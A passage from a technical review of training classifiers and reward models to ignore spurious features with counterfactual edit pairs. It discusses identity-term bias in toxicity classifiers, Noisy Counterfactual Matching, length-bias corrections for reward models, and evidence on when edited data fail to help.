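| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Every training term replaced by one placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
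| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Augmentation barely helped, and on artificial non-toxic sentences it raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. One reason may be that it rewards correct labels rather than equal scores, and scores of 0.05 and 0.30 both count as non-toxic. Pairing nearly closed the gap for the 35 terms used in training, with no loss in overall ranking accuracy, but did little for other terms. A developer who tested only the training terms would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

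Some pairs should not have equal scores. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity terms. Exempting a pair from the penalty therefore does not guarantee that the model will still score its two comments differently. With the penalty on all comments and λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, swapping the term should have changed the answer.

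Pairing did not produce equalized odds either. With λ = 1, the average difference between identity terms in accuracy on non-toxic comments fell from 0.084 to 0.039, but the difference on toxic comments rose from 0.082 to 0.104. If two terms occur in different contexts, a model can classify every real comment correctly and still misclassify every comment in which the terms are swapped.

### Constraints from noisy pairs

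Real edits rarely change only one feature. In the two-feature model, suppose an edit meant to raise length by 1 also raises quality by 0.1. The constraint becomes 0.1a + b = 0, which leaves a small negative weight on length. Another edit that raises length by 1 but lowers quality by 0.1 adds the constraint −0.1a + b = 0. Together, the two constraints force both weights to zero, so the model can no longer use quality.

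*From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes Noisy Counterfactual Matching (NCM) to deal with this. NCM puts the differences between the members of each pair into a matrix, finds the r directions along which the pairs differ most, and requires the model's weights to be perpendicular to only those directions. For the two edits above and r = 1, the main direction is pure length, because the errors in quality cancel. They would not cancel if every edit raised quality, as happens when a rewriter always corrects typos.

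Their guarantee covers linear models and assumes that the test data differ from the training data only in features that do not influence the label. For logistic regression it is

test loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ‖ √(v₁D² + vₛ₊₁).

- ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the model's weights.
- v₁, v₂ and so on measure how far the test data have shifted along each spurious direction, largest first.
- D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the directions found from the pairs are from the true ones.
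- s is r or the number of spurious directions, whichever is smaller.

With no pairs, s and D are both 0 and the extra term is ‖θ‖√v₁, so the bound gets worse as the shift grows. With perfect pairs that cover every spurious direction, the extra term disappears. This takes only as many pairs as there are spurious directions, if each pair covers a new one. For example, a hundred pairs that all replace grass with sand may cover only one direction.

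The bound on D is proportional to the noise in the pairs divided by how strongly they vary along the weakest direction that NCM has to find, so it depends on both the quality and the diversity of the pairs. A small r leaves some spurious directions free, while a large r removes useful features and raises the training loss.

In a simulation with 20 spurious features, a model trained with 20 perfect pairs did as well as one trained directly on the test distribution. Slightly noisy pairs worked about as well, but very noisy ones did not. Bai and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on top of CLIP, a pretrained image model that they left unchanged. The table compares kinds of pairs on the Waterbirds images and on the coloured digits, where perfect use of the digit would give 75% accuracy.

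| Training | Coloured digits, test accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3% | 78.1% |
| IRM | 11.8% | 70.7% |
| NCM, counterfactual pairs | 69.3% | 81.2% |
| NCM, pairs of similar images | 64.9% | 52.1% |
| NCM, random pairs | 17.6% | 26.9% |

On Waterbirds, bad pairs lowered accuracy far more than good pairs raised it. Results also depend on how a method uses its pairs. MatchDG, an earlier method that aligns the representations of the two members, reached only 18.1% on the digits with the counterfactual pairs. The comparison with IRM is uneven because recolouring an image requires knowing that colour is the nuisance attribute, and IRM is not given that information. LISA, which blends training images instead of pairing them, also reached 69.3%. All these figures measure accuracy, not flip rates.

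### Pairs for reward models

A reward model trained only to score both answers in a pair equally could do so by giving every answer the same score. Recent methods therefore combine pairs whose scores should differ with some way of reducing the influence of surface features.

CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts by asking a language model which qualities matter for a given question, such as accuracy or conciseness. The language model then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. These are the sensitivity pairs. For the neutral pairs, the researchers put two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. In one example, two summaries of the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about computer cables. If Δ is the difference between the two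 scores, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest at Δ = 0.

An advantage over the binned MMD penalty is that this method doesn't require a list of nuisance attributes in advance. But equal rewards under an irrelevant question do not imply equal rewards under a relevant one. For example, a reward equal to relevance × (quality + length) would give both summaries almost zero under the cable question and still favour padding under the relevant question.

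The main comparison is with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method whose training data also includes answers to other questions. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, and reWordBench repeats the test after changes that should not affect the choice. The last column covers 761 RewardBench comparisons in which the better answer is at least 100 tokens shorter.

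| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Better answer much shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 73.1% | 83.2% |

CROME beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, though it did much worse on one that appends code. The last column is weak evidence of invariance to length, since a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. When the researchers built the edits around emoji, length, formatting, fluency and grammatical voice instead of the qualities that matter, RewardBench accuracy fell considerably. RewardBench accuracy measures how well a model recognises good answers, so the fall does not show that editing length is a poor way to make a model ignore length.

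Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, test for length bias by editing the length of answers. When a reward model prefers answer A to a shorter answer B, GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about B's length while keeping its content, or lengthens B to match A's length. If the preference reverses in more than half of such comparisons, they classify the original pair as length-biased. They selected 49,861 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and classified 47.43% of them as length-biased.

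They train the model to prefer B to the shortened A from each reversal. They also degrade the content of answers without changing their length, and train the model to prefer the originals. The method is a form of augmentation, because the loss never compares an answer with its own shortened version. It depends on the reference reward model being right once the lengths match. If people had good reasons to prefer A, the new label is wrong.

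On comparisons in which people preferred a much shorter answer, retraining raised the reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. On the first version of RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing would give 50% on both, so these figures show that the reward model stopped favouring long answers, but not that it learned to recognise good ones. The language models that Kim and colleagues trained on the rewards are better evidence of that. In length-corrected comparisons against Llama-2-7B-chat, the model trained on the new rewards won 37.2% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the model trained on the original rewards, and its answers were about half as long.

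Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits to decide how much each human preference should count. Fixed rules tone down the formatting, wordiness or stock phrases of the preferred answer. At each training step, the method measures how much these edits change that answer's lead over the rejected one and how often they reverse the order. The sensitivity s and the weight w of the comparison are

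s = average change in the lead + μ × share of reversals,

w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where μ sets the importance of reversals. If toning down the formatting changes the lead by 0.6 without reversing it, the comparison gets 40% of its usual weight. The loss is the ordinary preference loss multiplied by w.

On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one on Qwen3-8B. Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned which shortcuts to use. Liu and colleagues also found that their edits caused smaller changes and fewer reversals after training. That improvement is indirect, since the loss has no term for equal scores. The method also edits only preferred answers.

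A developer who has pairs need not train on them. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used padded versions of reasoning steps to show that models that grade mathematical solutions favour longer steps. Its remedy instead combines a deduction for length, a learned estimate of the bias and a penalty on the squared correlation between score and length. When the corrected model chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B, accuracy on the MATH500 problems rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell by 44%. However, the correlation penalty is an even weaker constraint than matching, so it would not rule out the reward Q + 0.5L from the padding example.

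### Why edited data often fail to help

The main evidence against training on edits comes from a different kind of edit, in which a person changes something relevant to change the correct label. The model is supposed to learn that the unchanged parts do not matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows how this can fail.

Suppose a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence mentions two children eating pizza, and the second says "The two children are eating something." Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence turns an entailment into a contradiction. But the word "two" appears once with each label, so a model trained on such pairs may learn to ignore numbers. It may then miss the contradiction when "two" changes to "three".

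Joshi and He prove this for a linear model in which shortcuts are as informative during training as the relevant features. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal, training on the edits gives a larger error than training without them.

Their experiments support this. They trained the language model RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. Training on edits that insert words gave 79.3% accuracy on test edits of the same kind, compared with 74.9% for ordinary data. On test edits that change a negation, it gave 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary data. Including more kinds of edit, with the number of examples fixed, improved accuracy on the separate MNLI data. Edited data gave higher accuracy than the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. With the full edited set, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI was 70.0%, compared with 73.8% for ordinary data,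 while the older model BERT did about equally well with both.

The edits also strengthened existing shortcuts. Negation words predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the original. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

This objection applies less directly to edits that change only Z and keep the label. Training on these edits pushes the model to ignore Z but not the rest of the input. If the edits vary too little, the model still depends partly on Z, as with the held-out identity terms. The objection applies in full to CROME's sensitivity pairs and to the degraded answers of Kim and colleagues, because both change relevant features.

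Later work supports varied edits without overturning the finding about narrow ones. *DISCO: Distilling Counterfactuals with Large Language Models* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which is unrelated to the sDISCO penalty, used a large language model to generate edits. Compared with training on unedited data, training on these edits made smaller models 6 percentage points more robust on difficult tests and 10 points more consistent between the members of a pair, but improved generalisation to other data by only 2 points. *CATfOOD* (2023) tested question answering on six data sets unlike the training data. Varied machine-written edits beat every baseline on five of them, though the best source of edits differed between data sets.

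*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) points out that augmentation does not guarantee that a model represents the unedited features the same way in both members of a pair, and adds a penalty to align them. Checking the edits is also a problem. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared 15 models as judges of whether an edit had changed the label and found their verdicts inconsistent. The most reliable judges were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had no extra training for the task.

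### Choosing between pairs and matching

**Developers who have credible edits should train on pairs.** Pairing suits a network whose training loss the developer can change. A constraint like NCM's suits a linear classifier on a fixed representation, especially when there are few pairs. A developer who controls only the training data can fall back on augmentation and, judging by the linear calculation, should edit every example rather than a sample. With any of these methods, the developer should first remove pairs whose correct answers differ, then check after training that the model still treats those pairs differently.

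Matching is the method to use when Z is recorded but nobody can edit it, though it may still be possible to collect a few pairs. Bai and colleagues suggest examining the same specimen under two microscopes, or the same patient with two X-ray machines. Without pairs, the causal structure determines whether to match marginal or conditional distributions, and the result is evidence only about groups.

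**The two penalties can be combined when edits cover only part of the data.** A developer might have name swaps for résumés that mention gender only in the name, and no reliable edits for the rest. The loss can then include a pairing penalty on the first group and an MMD penalty on all the data. The matching condition has to be one that an invariant model would satisfy. In the two-feature model with ρ = 0.5, pairing requires b = 0 and marginal matching requires b = −0.5a, so enforcing both makes a = 0 and the model ignores quality too.

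Developers should always keep separate edits for testing. These should differ in kind from the training edits, for example by using other names, another rewriting model or human writers. At λ = 1, Garg and colleagues found a gap 12 times as large on held-out terms as on training terms. A developer who used only distribution matching needs test edits just as much, and a few hundred careful ones are enough to be useful. Developers of a reward model should also measure other features of the answers from the language model trained with it, in case one bias has replaced another.
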